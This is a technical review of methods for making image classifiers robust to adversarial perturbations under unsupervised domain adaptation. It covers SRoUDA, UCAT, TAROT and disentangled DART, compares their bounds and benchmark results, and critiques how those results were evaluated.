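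Removing either term that the bound suggested also reduced robustness. Without the pseudo-label term, accuracy under PGD fell to 81.3%, 53.6% and 63.8% on the three pairs. Without alignment, it fell to 90.9%, 45.1% and 76.3%. The 45.1% is surprisingly low, because adversarial training with checked pseudo-labels reached 58.6% on that pair without any source images. Clean source images may have made the network less robust when nothing aligned them with the attacked target images.

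These ablations probably overstate the usual benefit of the full method. Wang and colleagues picked the three pairs at random, but only from those on which divergence-aware DART came first. None of the three pairs comes from VisDA-2017 or Office-Home, where divergence-aware DART's lead over the simple baselines was smallest.

They also replaced DANN with other alignment methods on the pair from photographs to sketches. With CORAL, which matches the correlations between features in the two domains, divergence-aware DART using attacked source images reached 80.5% under PGD, up from 78.1% with DANN. The same change lowered ARTUDA from 70.4% to 34.2%. Divergence-aware DART therefore seems less dependent than ARTUDA on the choice of alignment loss, although a single pair is limited evidence.

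### The conflict with the 2022 result

On the same transfer from renderings to photographs, Lo and Patel's network with fixed pseudo-labels had reached only 33.1% clean accuracy, less than half of Wang and colleagues' 69.6%. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Lo and Patel | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Renderings to photographs | Both, averaged in the main results |
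| Budget ε | 3/255 | 2/255 |
| Attack in training | FGSM | Five-step PGD |
| Batch normalisation | Active | Frozen |
| Loss | Source labels, pseudo-labels and alignment | Pseudo-labels only |

The direction of transfer explains part of the gap between 33.1% and the average of 77.7% in the main results, but not the gap that remains on the same transfer. The attacks used in testing don't explain it either, since both figures are for clean photographs. The increase in training budget from 2/255 to 3/255 seems too small to explain it, though a larger budget can lower clean accuracy a lot.

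In the ablations, divergence-aware DART with clean source images and fixed pseudo-labels did about as well as training on pseudo-labels alone on all three pairs. Its loss has the same three terms as Lo and Patel's failed version, but it weights them differently and includes the alignment term in its attack. This combination of terms can therefore work, but Wang and colleagues did not test it on VisDA-2017.

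Batch normalisation is a more plausible cause. Lo and Patel's loss contained clean renderings and attacked photographs but no clean photographs, so the running averages used in testing may have been a poor fit for clean photographs. Their KL variant used clean photographs to compute its targets, so it may have partly avoided this problem. Frozen layers keep the same averages throughout training and testing.

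The starting weights may matter too. Wang and colleagues started from a trained DANN that already agreed with nearly all of the pseudo-labels, so adversarial training only had to make those predictions stable, not teach the network the classes as well. They also used labelled photographs to choose the learning rate, the weights and the stopping point. If a network reached good accuracy early and then got worse, they would have kept the earlier version.

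No experiment isolates the cause. A direct test would start from the 2022 settings and change one at a time, beginning with batch normalisation and the starting weights. Without such a test, the results show only that pseudo-labels can fail in the 2022 setup and work well in the benchmark's.

The later result also shows that a student can be more accurate than the pseudo-labels it was trained on. In adaptation from photographs to renderings, the undefended DANN teacher had 78.6% clean accuracy. The student trained on its pseudo-labels reached 85.7% on clean images and 82.0% under PGD, both higher than the teacher's clean accuracy.

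### Target labels in model selection

None of the methods in the benchmark trains on target labels, but all of them benefited from them. Wang and colleagues set aside part of each target dataset as a labelled validation set, which they used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They call this an oracle setting and say it is common in domain adaptation research. They also note that their results are an upper limit on what the methods can achieve without a labelled validation set.

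They describe the validation set as small, but it contained 20% of the target images, or 10% for VisDA-2017. That is about 5,500 labelled photographs for VisDA-2017 and about 19,000 labelled images when SVHN is the target. By comparison, the whole labelled training set in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Uesato and colleagues had 4,000 images. The validation set is much smaller for the artistic images in Office-Home, with about 485 labels.

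Choosing between trained models uses far less of the information in the labels than training on them would, but it can still matter a lot when some settings fail completely. The random search varied the weights on alignment and pseudo-labels between 0.1 and 10, and the learning rate by a factor of about 30 outside the digit datasets. Someone without target labels would have to guess these values.

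Divergence-aware DART also uses the labels to decide when to update its pseudo-labels. The version in the ablation table that uses the current network's own labels gives a rough idea of how much this helps, because it updates them without a check. Its accuracy under PGD was 2.3 and 3.2 points lower on the digit pairs and 11.3 points lower from photographs to sketches. Part of the difference may come from updating at every step instead of at intervals. This version still relied on labelled images to choose its settings and stopping point.

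Wang and colleagues suggest that a label-free selection criterion could replace the validation set, and cite a 2020 survey of such criteria by Garrett Wilson and Diane Cook. They did not test one, so the benchmark doesn't show how much accuracy the change would sacrifice.

The example with two labellings shows why no such criterion can be reliable in general. One common approach estimates target error from labelled source images, giving more weight to those that resemble the target. In the example, the domains have the same distribution, so all the weights are equal and the estimated error is 0% for both labellings. Another approach, reverse validation, uses the candidate model to label the target images, trains a second model on those labels, and tests it on the labelled source images. The second model would learn the same rule and score 100% in both cases. The candidate model's confidence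 in its predictions would also be the same. All these criteria use only labelled source images and unlabelled target images, so they give the same result whether the model is always right on the target or always wrong. They can still be useful when γ is small, but they cannot be used to check whether γ is small.

Robustness makes selection slightly easier in one respect. By the earlier inequality, robust error is at most clean error plus the share of images whose predicted class an attack can change. We can estimate that share on unlabelled target images, so only the clean error remains to be estimated without labels. The selection criterion must still include clean error, because selecting for stability alone would favour a constant classifier.

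A small labelled sample would be a safer check. If true accuracy is 70%, an estimate from 100 randomly chosen images has a standard error of about 4.6 points. A sample of that size is enough to detect a failure such as Lo and Patel's 33.1%, but not to separate divergence-aware DART from plain pseudo-labels on VisDA-2017, where the averages differ by 1.5 points. With 5,500 images, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points.

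Anyone with that many target labels could also train on them. In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues asked how best to combine a few labelled target examples with many from the source. DomainRobust has no baseline that trains on both, so it cannot show whether model selection is the best use of 5,500 labelled photographs.

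## Larger perturbations and the errors of the teacher

Wang and colleagues ran their main tests at ε = 2/255, but research on CIFAR-10 usually allows the attacker 8/255. Training against a larger budget tends to lower a network's clean accuracy, which is a particular problem if the same network supplies the pseudo-labels. Several groups have developed methods meant to keep the labels accurate, and Yang and colleagues compared some of these methods at budgets up to 16/255. They also found that at large budgets, even with better labels, training can fail completely unless the network is already slightly robust at the start.

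### Confirmation bias

A network that trains on its own predictions treats its mistakes as correct answers and becomes more confident in them. This is called confirmation bias. For example, the earlier two-class model, with the score 2x₁ − x₂, gives the wrong class, +1, a probability of 0.69 for the input (0.5, 0.2). After ten steps of adversarial training on its own label, with the same settings as before, this probability is 0.83. A filter that accepts only labels with a confidence above 0.8 would reject this label before the training and accept it afterwards, although it is still wrong.

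ARTUDA compares the network's prediction for each perturbed photograph with its current prediction for the clean one. Yang and colleagues argue that as the network becomes more robust, its predictions on clean photographs become less accurate, and so do the targets it trains on. In their tests on Office-31, ARTUDA's clean accuracy fell from 75.68% at ε = 4/255 to 63.55% at 8/255 and 43.39% at 16/255. Huang and colleagues also blame accumulating errors when one network has to adapt to the target domain and match its own predictions.

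Confirmation bias would cause this drop in accuracy, but unsuitable training settings could too. Wang and colleagues found that a network's own labels were better than fixed ones on two pairs of digit datasets.

### SRoUDA: a teacher that learns from its student

One remedy is to keep correcting the teacher during training. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SRoUDA*, do this with the labelled source images. They first train an ordinary teacher with MDD, using both domains and hiding random patches in some of the target images. The student starts as a copy of the teacher. Training then repeats three steps:

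1. The teacher labels a batch of target images.
2. A ten-step PGD attack perturbs these images using the teacher's labels, and the student trains on the result.
3. The updated student classifies unperturbed source images, and the teacher's weights change in the direction that would have lowered the student's loss on them.

The third step is a form of meta-learning, in which one training process adjusts another. If θ is the student's weights and g_ω(x_t) is the label from a teacher with weights ω, the student's update is

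$$\theta'(\omega) = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta, \tilde{x}_t, g_\omega(x_t)\big),$$

and the teacher's update aims to reduce L(θ′(ω), x_s, y_s). Suppose the teacher labels a photograph of a truck "car", and training on this label makes the student worse at recognising rendered trucks. The teacher then becomes less likely to give that label.

This feedback comes only from the source domain, so it cannot detect a wrong label that does no harm there. The meta step could even push the teacher away from correct target labels. In the earlier example where cats and dogs swapped places between the domains, it would do so because those labels would make the student worse on the source.

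On Office-31 with ε = 8/255, SRoUDA averaged 87.27% clean accuracy and 75.79% under 20-step PGD, compared with 79.78% and 53.21% for adversarial training on fixed pseudo-labels. The meta step accounts for only part of the improvement. Removing it lowered accuracy under PGD from 57.42% to 53.12% on one task and from 57.20% to 54.84% on another. The percentages correspond to a test set of 465 images, so the second difference is about 11 images.

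The meta step may not work by correcting labels. On one task, Zhu and colleagues found that pseudo-label accuracy hardly improved during training, even though the student improved. They suggest that some label noise may help adversarial training.

### UCAT: selected labels and source anchors

Zhang, Chao and Yan (2023) use the source images differently in *Towards Adversarial Robustness in Unlabeled Target Domains*, first released in November 2020, before RFA and ARTUDA. Their method, unsupervised cross-domain adversarial training (UCAT), addresses a weakness of consistency losses. Suppose an attack gives a handwritten 4 the features of a 9. Training can make the two predictions agree by moving the perturbed image back to the 4s or by moving the clean image to the 9s, and without a label the loss does not penalise the wrong choice. When they transferred from MNIST to MNIST-M, Zhang, Chao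 and Yan found that the perturbed 4s lay close to the clean ones, but both were among the 9s.

UCAT therefore ties both versions of the image to labelled source images. A network adversarially trained on the source computes features for unperturbed source images, and these stay fixed as anchors. Let D be the distance between a target image's features and an anchor, and D̃ the same distance after an attack. The loss for the pair is

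$$
\begin{cases}
D^2 + \tilde{D}^2 & \text{if the pseudo-label matches the anchor's class,}\\
[m-D]_+^2 + [m-\tilde{D}]_+^2 & \text{otherwise,}
\end{cases}
$$

where [a]₊ is a if a is positive and 0 if not. With m = 25, the value for most of their datasets, a clean image at a distance of 20 from an anchor of another class adds 25 to the loss, and one at a distance of 30 adds nothing. The full objective also includes a consistency loss and the loss of an ordinary adaptation method.

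A wrong pseudo-label would pull an image towards the wrong anchors, so UCAT uses only confident pseudo-labels, with a separate confidence threshold for each class. It sets the thresholds on source images, whose true labels are known, by balancing the share of images kept against the quality of their pseudo-labels. These thresholds correlated well with those that target labels would have given (0.80 to 0.86 on four tasks), but their benefit over a single threshold was small. From MNIST to USPS, a threshold of 0.9 for every class kept 72.4% of the images, with 84.3% of the pseudo-labels correct, while UCAT's thresholds kept 74.3%, with 84.5% correct.

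These are the results on 10,000 VisDA-2017 photographs held out from training, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). All but the last row use SRDC, an adaptation method based on clustering.

| Method | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation with a consistency loss | 60.4% | 38.6% |
| Adaptation, then training on selected pseudo-labels | 66.3% | 46.2% |
| UCAT | 80.7% | 61.3% |
| Adversarial training with true target labels | 84.3% | 63.7% |

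UCAT came within 2.4 points of the robustness achieved with true labels. A stronger attack with 100 steps reduced its accuracy to 56.1%, and Zhang, Chao and Yan did not test it with AutoAttack.

The anchors seem to matter much more than the thresholds. On the Amazon-to-webcam task of Office-31, removing the anchor loss lowered accuracy under PGD from 68.4% to 50.3%, while using a single threshold of 0.9 lowered it only to 65.3%.

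UCAT also shows that a network can safely label its own data in some conditions. The source network supplies the pseudo-labels until training converges, and then the student supplies them. Without this switch, accuracy under PGD on the same task was only 56.6%. The source network had never adapted to the target, so its labels were probably poor enough for the student to improve on them, and the anchors may have kept the student from drifting.

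*A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* also selects labels by confidence, but lowers the threshold as training proceeds. The threshold starts at 0.85 and falls by a tenth per cycle, reaching its minimum of 0.7 after two cycles. Although the title mentions reinforcement learning, this stage is ordinary training on pseudo-labels, without policy optimisation. The main results are for perturbations of 2/255, so they don't show whether the schedule works against stronger attacks.

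### Attention to the wrong parts of an image

Wrong labels may also change which parts of an image a network relies on. Soni and Dutta (2025), in *Toward Improving Robustness and Accuracy in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, studied this with attention maps, which show how strongly each region of an image activates a layer. In one example, an ordinary network recognised a desk lamp from its shape and light, but after an attack it focused on other regions and classified the lamp as a radio. A network trained with noisy pseudo-labels focused on the background and classified the lamp as a computer.

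Their method gives the clean image to a frozen copy of the adapted network and the perturbed image to the student, which trains to match the copy's attention maps as well as the pseudo-label. A second update then refines the pseudo-labels using feedback from the source domain, as in SRoUDA. It gives a pseudo-label more weight if training on it has just improved the network's predictions for labelled source images.

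Soni and Dutta tested the two parts separately at ε = 8/255 on PACS, transferring from photographs to sketches. Adversarial training on pseudo-labels reached 59.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Matching attention maps raised this to 63.2%, refining the labels raised it to 67.7%, and doing both raised it to 74.3%. Correcting labels helped more than correcting attention. The experiment doesn't show that noisy labels caused the shift in attention, since an attack alone can shift attention, as with the desk lamp. A direct test would vary the share of wrong labels and measure the change in the maps.

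### The bound behind TAROT

A simpler way to avoid confirmation bias is to have a fixed teacher, an ordinary adapted network, label the target images once. Its labels can't get worse as the student becomes more robust, but they can't improve either, so the student's robust error depends on the teacher's clean error. Yang and colleagues expect this to be a serious limitation on large or varied targets, where the teacher makes more mistakes and nothing in the student's training relates the target to the labelled source. They therefore combine the fixed teacher with domain alignment in a method called TAROT (transferring adversarially robust training), which they derive from a new bound on target error.

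The bound uses margins. If f_k(x) is a classifier's score for class k, its margin for class y is the score for y minus the highest score for any other class. If the margin for y is negative, the classifier predicts another class. The function Φ_ρ turns a margin into a penalty, which is 1 for margins of zero or less, 0 for margins of at least ρ, and falls linearly in between. With ρ = 2, for example, scores of 3 for "train" and 2.2 for "horse" give "train" a margin of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.6. If an attack reduces the margin to 0.2, the penalty rises to 0.9.

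Now let a second classifier f′ label the clean images with its predictions h_{f′}(x). The robust margin disparity is the average penalty of f for those labels under the worst attack:

$$\mathrm{disp}^{\mathrm{rob}}_T(f', f) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Phi_\rho\Big(\mathrm{margin}_f\big(x+\delta,\, h_{f'}(x)\big)\Big).$$

Without the attack, the same formula gives an ordinary disparity on the source, disp_S. The difference between the domains is then

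$$d(f) = \max_{f'}\left[\mathrm{disp}^{\mathrm{rob}}_T(f',f) - \mathrm{disp}_S(f',f)\right].$$

It is large if some f′ nearly agrees with f on clean renderings but disagrees with it on attacked photographs. The bound is

$$\mathrm{err}^{\mathrm{rob}}_T(f) \le R_S(f) + d(f) + \lambda,$$

where R_S(f) is the average penalty on the source for the true labels. λ is the smallest sum of such penalties on the two domains that any single classifier can achieve, so it depends on target labels.

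For example, suppose each error or disagreement counts as 1. The classifier f is wrong on 5% of the renderings, and the best joint classifier is wrong on 2% of the renderings and 4% of the photographs. The two disagree on 6% of the renderings, and on 30% of the photographs under attack. If we knew the best joint classifier, we could use it as the teacher and limit f's robust error to 30% + 4% = 34%. Since we don't, the bound takes the maximum over every possible f′. For the best joint classifier, the three terms are 5%, 30% − 6% = 24%, and 2% + 4% = 6%, so the bound is at least 35%.

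Unlike the bound by Wang and colleagues, this one measures the joint error λ only on clean images. If a classifier that works on both domains exists, a stronger attack does not increase λ. The damage from the attack appears entirely in d(f).

With a finite sample, the bound gains several more terms, including 2εL/ρ, where L is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the scores relative to the size of the perturbation. Yang and colleagues use this term to explain why it helps to start from a robust network, which has a smaller L. But the term is far too large for the bound to guarantee anything. On one Office-Home task, they measured an average L of 6,654 for a network trained on pseudo-labels without attacks and 1,015 after adversarial training at 8/255. Even with the lower value, the term is about 64/ρ, so ρ would have to exceed 64 for the bound to be below 100%.

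### From the bound to the algorithm

TAROT's network has a feature extractor and two classification heads. The main head gives the answers, and the auxiliary head plays the part of f′. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train an ordinary MDD network on both domains, and use it to label every target image once.
2. Start the new feature extractor from an ImageNet network adversarially trained at ε = 1/255.
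3. Perturb each batch of target images with ten PGD steps against the main head, using the fixed pseudo-labels.
4. Update the extractor and main head to reduce the joint loss

$$L(\tilde{x}_t, \hat{y}_t) + \alpha\left[L(x_s, y_s) + \text{discrepancy}\right].$$

5. Update the auxiliary head to increase the discrepancy.

The auxiliary head learns to agree with the main head on clean source images. On perturbed target images, it learns to disagree with the main head's predictions for the clean versions. It can do both only if the features of the two sets differ, so the extractor learns to make them alike. With α = 0, the method reduces to adversarial training on fixed pseudo-labels.

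The loss does not follow the bound exactly. In the bound, the attack acts on f, but in the discrepancy loss, the perturbed images go through the auxiliary head. TAROT also reuses the perturbations from the third step instead of searching for those that increase the discrepancy most, which saves computation.

The source images remain unperturbed, as in the bound. When Yang and colleagues perturbed them too, average accuracy on Office-Home under AutoAttack at 16/255 fell from 46.80% to 44.24%.

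### Results up to 16/255

Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over the six Office-31 tasks. Every method started from a robust ImageNet network.

| Method | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTUDA | 75.68 / 73.50 | 63.55 / 56.45 | 43.39 / 24.15 |
| RFA | 81.29 / 76.13 | 78.85 / 55.03 | 77.00 / 9.32 |
| SRoUDA | 88.00 / 86.01 | 83.24 / 75.41 | 74.62 / 44.15 |
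| Fixed pseudo-labels | 88.21 / 88.11 | 89.04 / 88.35 | 88.03 / 82.95 |
| TAROT | 89.24 / 88.89 | 89.25 / 88.79 | 89.31 / 83.27 |

Some of the paper's printed averages do not match its results for the individual tasks. For TAROT at the two smaller budgets, the table gives averages recalculated from those results, and these averages are up to 1.8 points lower than the printed ones. SRoUDA's clean accuracy at 16/255 should be 75.45%.

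Fixed pseudo-labels did far better than the three older methods at 16/255, and TAROT did only slightly better than fixed pseudo-labels. Its advantage under AutoAttack was less than one point at every budget. On Office-Home, its advantage was 0.6 points at 8/255 and 2.4 points at 16/255.

Alignment helped more on DomainNet, where the pseudo-labels are much less accurate. Over 20 transfers between five of its domains, with ε = 4/255, training on fixed pseudo-labels averaged 28.6% clean accuracy and 19.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, while TAROT averaged 35.7% and 22.2%. This supports the argument that a fixed teacher is not enough when the target is difficult, although most of the gain was in clean accuracy.

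The Office-31 accuracies under attack are surprisingly high, given that the best CIFAR-10 model scores less than 74% at 8/255. One reason is that Yang and colleagues tested on images the network had trained on. Their accuracies for the digital SLR domain all correspond to whole numbers out of 498, the total number of images in that domain. Testing on the training images is common in domain adaptation because those images are unlabelled. But a network can learn to withstand attacks on its training images without becoming robust on new ones, as Schmidt and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

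UCAT's results suggest that the effect is large. On held-out Office-31 images, it averaged 89.4% clean accuracy, about the same as TAROT, but only 62.6% under PGD at about 8/255. The overlap may not explain the whole gap, because the methods also differ in other ways. But it affects every method in the table, so the figures are weak evidence of protection on new photographs.

### Why the starting network matters

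Yang and colleagues repeated their experiments starting from an ordinary ImageNet network. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over the three Office-Home tasks whose target domain is everyday photographs.

| ε | Fixed pseudo-labels, ordinary start | Fixed pseudo-labels, robust start | TAROT, ordinary start | TAROT, robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76.36 / 71.98 | 76.61 / 74.25 | 76.85 / 72.18 | 77.00 / 75.01 |
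| 6/255 | 58.16 / 27.39 | 76.57 / 71.26 | 75.64 / 49.15 | 77.16 / 72.29 |
| 8/255 | 10.83 / 1.72 | 76.50 / 67.45 | 66.63 / 25.57 | 77.07 / 68.36 |
| 16/255 | 5.21 / 0.05 | 72.02 / 39.45 | 21.05 / 0.79 | 75.94 / 41.66 |

The starting network hardly mattered at 2/255, but at 8/255 training on fixed pseudo-labels failed from an ordinary network and worked well from a robust one. The failure seems to come from the optimisation itself. Yang and colleagues report that without robust pre-training, the training loss sometimes did not fall at all at large budgets. Wrong labels cannot explain the failure, because the labels came from the same kind of teacher in both cases and were good enough for 76.50% clean accuracy.

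The extra terms in TAROT made training more stable. With an ordinary start at 8/255, TAROT's clean accuracy was 56 points higher than that of fixed pseudo-labels, perhaps because the clean, correctly labelled source images gave the model an easier task to learn first. When both methods had a robust start, the difference was less than a point.

Pre-training at 1/255 was enough to make training at 16/255 possible, so the starting network does not need to be robust at the larger budget. But like RFA, this approach still depends on ImageNet labels.

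The ablation is unlikely to explain why pseudo-labels failed for Lo and Patel at 3/255. Even at 4/255, fixed pseudo-labels from an ordinary start reached 75.79% clean accuracy and 58.03% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Robustness on other domains

Yang and colleagues also tested the networks on source images and on domains not used in training. The table shows their VisDA-2017 results at 8/255, again with clean accuracy first, followed by accuracy under AutoAttack.

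| Method | Photographs (target) | Renderings (source) |
|---|---|---|
| ARTUDA | 10.73 / 0.00 | 61.43 / 5.70 |
| RFA | 64.86 / 8.65 | 99.41 / 33.55 |
| SRoUDA | 24.44 / 0.20 | 48.56 / 24.05 |
| Fixed pseudo-labels | 66.71 / 37.83 | 40.98 / 24.09 |
| TAROT | 67.12 / 37.77 | 85.18 / 51.21 |

TAROT tied with fixed pseudo-labels on photographs but was more than twice as robust on renderings. Part of the reason is that TAROT trains on the renderings and their labels, while the pseudo-label method uses only photographs. No experiment separates the effect of this extra training data from that of alignment. TAROT never adversarially perturbs renderings during training, so at least some of its robustness on them must have carried over from the perturbed photographs or from pre-training.

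On VisDA-2017, the choice of α involves a small trade-off between the two domains. As α rose from 0 to 1, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 38.71% to 35.48% on photographs. On renderings, it rose from 24.69% to a peak of 51.21% at α = 0.1, then fell to 34.32%. In the DomainNet transfer from clip art to photographs, however, the highest α was best for both domains.

The gains on unseen domains were smaller. Yang and colleagues trained on Office-Home at 8/255, with everyday photographs as the target and each of the other three domains in turn as the source, and tested on the two domains left out. Over these six tests, fixed pseudo-labels averaged 43.3% clean accuracy and 28.2% under AutoAttack, while TAROT averaged 47.9% and 29.8%. TAROT's features therefore transfer somewhat better to new kinds of images, but the gain shrinks from 4.6 points on clean images to 1.6 under attack. The paper's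 own averages show a much larger advantage because they include the source domain.

### Were the older methods tuned fairly?

Lo and Patel developed ARTUDA at ε = 3/255, and Awais and colleagues tested RFA at the same budget. Zhu and colleagues designed SRoUDA for 8/255. Yang and colleagues ran all three at up to 16/255, with the same learning rate, number of epochs and other general settings for every method. They chose α separately for each dataset but do not describe a similar search for the older methods. Shared settings simplify a comparison but can favour some methods.

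RFA's collapse at 16/255 is unsurprising, because it never attacks an image during adaptation. At 8/255 on Office-31, SRoUDA's 75.41% under AutoAttack was close to the 75.79% under PGD that Zhu and colleagues had reported. But on the task from digital SLR to Amazon images, its clean accuracy was 49.38% in the new test and 72.47% in the original one. At 16/255, SRoUDA fell to 17.93% on this task, which lowered the average considerably.

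The strongest evidence of a tuning problem comes from VisDA-2017, where Soni and Dutta tested several of the same methods at 8/255. The table gives only clean accuracy on photographs, which doesn't depend on the attack used for testing.

| Method | Yang and colleagues | Soni and Dutta |
|---|---|---|
| ARTUDA | 10.73% | 54.9% |
| SRoUDA | 24.44% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial training on fixed pseudo-labels | 66.71% | 49.6% |

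The order of the three methods is reversed. ARTUDA's 10.73% is below the 18.8% a classifier would get by labelling every photograph "car", so training failed. The other result suggests that this failure was avoidable, though Soni and Dutta cite an image segmentation paper as the source of ARTUDA, so their version may differ. For fixed pseudo-labels, the difference is in the opposite direction, and the robust start that Yang and colleagues used probably explains much of it.

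Their large margins over ARTUDA and SRoUDA therefore reflect one set of training choices, not the best each method can do at a large budget. The comparison between TAROT and fixed pseudo-labels is more reliable, because both use the same teacher, starting network and attack. A fair ranking of the older methods would require searching for suitable settings for each one at 8/255 and 16/255, as Wang and colleagues did at 2/255, and testing the results on new target images.

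## Separating adaptation from robustness training

TAROT's network learns to classify the target images and to withstand attacks on them in the same training run. Huang and colleagues argue that these two tasks interfere, so in their method an ordinary network first adapts to the target, and a second network then learns robustness by copying it. They call this disentangled adversarial robustness training, or disentangled DART, which is unrelated to the divergence-aware DART of Wang and colleagues. On Office-31, it reached 88.0% accuracy on clean images and 87.4% under attack, but problems with the tests make this result hard to trust.

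### The entanglement argument

In UCAT's example, an attack gave a handwritten 4 the features of a 9. A consistency loss could make the network's predictions for the clean and attacked images agree by changing the clean prediction to 9 as well. The wrong answer then becomes the target for the next attack. If the clean prediction was wrong from the start, training copies the mistake to the attacked image.

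Huang and colleagues call this entanglement. ARTUDA partly avoids it by treating the clean prediction as a constant during each update. But both predictions come from the same weights, so training on the attacked image can still change the clean prediction.

They support the argument with an inequality. Let C be the network's clean error on the target, R its error under attack, and D the share of images whose predicted class the attack changes. Then

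$$R + C \;\le\; D + 2C.$$

This is the earlier bound R ≤ D + C with C added to both sides. Huang and colleagues point out that the clean predictions affect both terms on the right, so reducing one may increase the other.

The inequality allows such a conflict but does not prove it. It holds for every network, including one that classifies all clean and attacked images correctly and so has D and C both equal to zero. A proof would have to show that a small D forces C to be large. This happens in Zhang and colleagues' example with alternating intervals, but because of the data. A second network would not help there, because the final classifier would still have to be both accurate and stable.

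Their new bound brings in a teacher g with clean error C_g. For a student f, it is

$$R + C \;\le\; \Pr[f(\tilde{x}) \ne g(x)] + \Pr[f(x) \ne g(x)] + 2C_g,$$

where x̃ is the attacked version of x. If the student is its own teacher, the middle term is zero and the first inequality returns, so the new bound is not tighter in general. The practical difference is that the teacher is frozen, as in TAROT, so training can't change C_g. With CDAN as the teacher, C_g is 11.8% on Office-31 and 31.1% on Office-Home.

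The experiments do not isolate the effect of entanglement. Huang and colleagues added adversarial training to CDAN in two ways. The first version trains on clean and attacked source images, and aligns target images with source images separately for clean and attacked inputs. It does not compare the model's predictions for the clean and attacked versions of a target image. The second version adds a consistency loss that compares these predictions using the KL divergence, as TRADES does. On Office-31, clean accuracy fell from 88.2% to 69.9% with the first version and to 78.8% with the second. If the consistency loss were the main problem, the second version should have lost more clean accuracy than the first.

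A direct test would keep the loss the same and change only whether the labels come from the current network or a frozen one. Wang and colleagues made nearly this comparison with divergence-aware DART. The frozen network's labels worked better for transfer from photographs to sketches, but the current network's labels worked better on both pairs of digit datasets. Entanglement may therefore harm some transfers, but it does not seem to do so in general.

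### Copying a frozen teacher

The first step trains an ordinary adaptation network. Huang and colleagues tried CDAN, MDD and MCC, a method that reduces confusion between classes. The second step freezes this teacher and trains a student with the same architecture to minimise

$$\sum_{x}\Big[w(x)\,D\big(g(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde{x})\big) + w(x)\,D\big(g(x)\,\|\,f(x)\big) + \mathrm{MSE}\big(F_g(x), F_f(x)\big)\Big],$$

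where f(x) and g(x) now stand for lists of class probabilities, D is the KL divergence and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two networks' features. The first term trains the student to give the teacher's clean prediction on attacked images, and the other two train it to copy the teacher on clean images. The attack uses the teacher's predicted class as the label.

The weight w(x) is one minus the entropy of the teacher's prediction, with the entropy scaled so that a uniform prediction gets a weight of zero. With three classes, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a weight of 0.90, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.01. This reduces the influence of uncertain predictions, but a confident mistake still gets nearly full weight.

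The second step uses no source images and no domain alignment, so it is close to adversarial training on fixed pseudo-labels, the simple baseline that did well in tests by Wang and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. The second step adds soft targets, confidence weights and the two terms for clean images. Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with that baseline, so their results do not show how much these additions help.

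They did remove parts of their own loss. These are averages over two Office-31 tasks, Amazon to webcam and the reverse:

| Loss | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| Without the feature term | 76.6% | 65.5% |
| Without the KL term for clean images | 76.5% | 62.5% |
| Without either clean-image term | 66.4% | 54.3% |
| Without the term for attacked images | 78.9% | 34.7% |

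The clean-image terms mattered a lot, even for accuracy under attack. The last row is odd because that student was trained only to copy the teacher on clean images, and the teacher's clean accuracy on these tasks was 82.8%. A student that started with the teacher's weights would already match it and should have stayed near 82.8%. The student therefore probably started from other weights, in which case the second step retrains a network instead of hardening an existing one.

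Using true labels in the training attack made almost no difference. On Office-Home, average accuracy rose from 66.6% to 66.9% on clean images and from 66.6% to 66.8% under attack. The outer step used the teacher's predictions in both versions. In the earlier two-class example, a wrong label also did less damage in the attack than in the outer step.

The quality of the teacher mattered much more. When Huang and colleagues trained a teacher with the true target labels, clean accuracy on Office-31 rose to 100%. However, like Yang and colleagues, they tested on the same target images that the networks had trained on.

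### Results under three attacks

The main results use I-FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM that works like PGD without a random start. Huang and colleagues also tested the CDAN versions with PGD and AutoAttack. A few of their printed averages do not match the individual task results, and in those cases the table gives the average of the task results.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | I-FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
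|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | No defence | 88.2% | 34.7% | 35.7% | 12.5% |
| | Adversarial training | 69.9% | 59.1% | 66.3% | 25.8% |
| | TRADES | 78.8% | 63.9% | 67.4% | 32.7% |
| | Disentangled DART | 88.0% | 87.4% | 86.7% | 84.9% |
| Office-Home | No defence | 68.9% | 34.5% | 38.5% | 18.5% |
| | Adversarial training | 58.2% | 51.0% | 52.3% | 27.6% |
| | TRADES | 62.9% | 57.7% | 55.1% | 31.4% |
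| | Disentangled DART | 66.6% | 66.6% | 65.1% | 63.4% |

AutoAttack roughly halved the accuracy of the two rival defences compared with PGD, but took less than two points from disentangled DART.

The advantage was much smaller with UPA, an adaptation method that filters uncertain pseudo-labels. On Office-31, adversarial training with UPA reached 86.6% on clean images and 74.9% under attack, while disentangled DART reached 88.4% and 78.0%. Huang and colleagues also tested the method on classifying Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. Disentangled DART reached 90.7% clean accuracy but only 58.9% under attack, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

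### Accuracy that is too high under attack

An attacker is allowed to leave an image unchanged, so a network's true worst-case accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy. Yet some published accuracies are higher under attack. When adapting from Amazon to webcam images, disentangled DART with CDAN scored 94.1% on clean images and 94.7% under I-FGSM, a difference of about five images. On Office-Home, accuracy when adapting from artistic images to product photographs was 66.2% without an attack and 67.2% under AutoAttack. The standard AutoAttack program attacks only images that the network already classifies correctly, so it cannot produce a higher accuracy under attack for the network it is testing.

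The largest excess of attacked accuracy over clean accuracy is for CDAN, a rival method. With adversarial training, its accuracy from digital SLR to Amazon images was 35.8% on clean images and 47.9% under PGD. The gap is about 340 of the 2,817 images, too many to be a rounding error. Attacked accuracy can exceed clean accuracy only if the perturbations correct more answers than they spoil.

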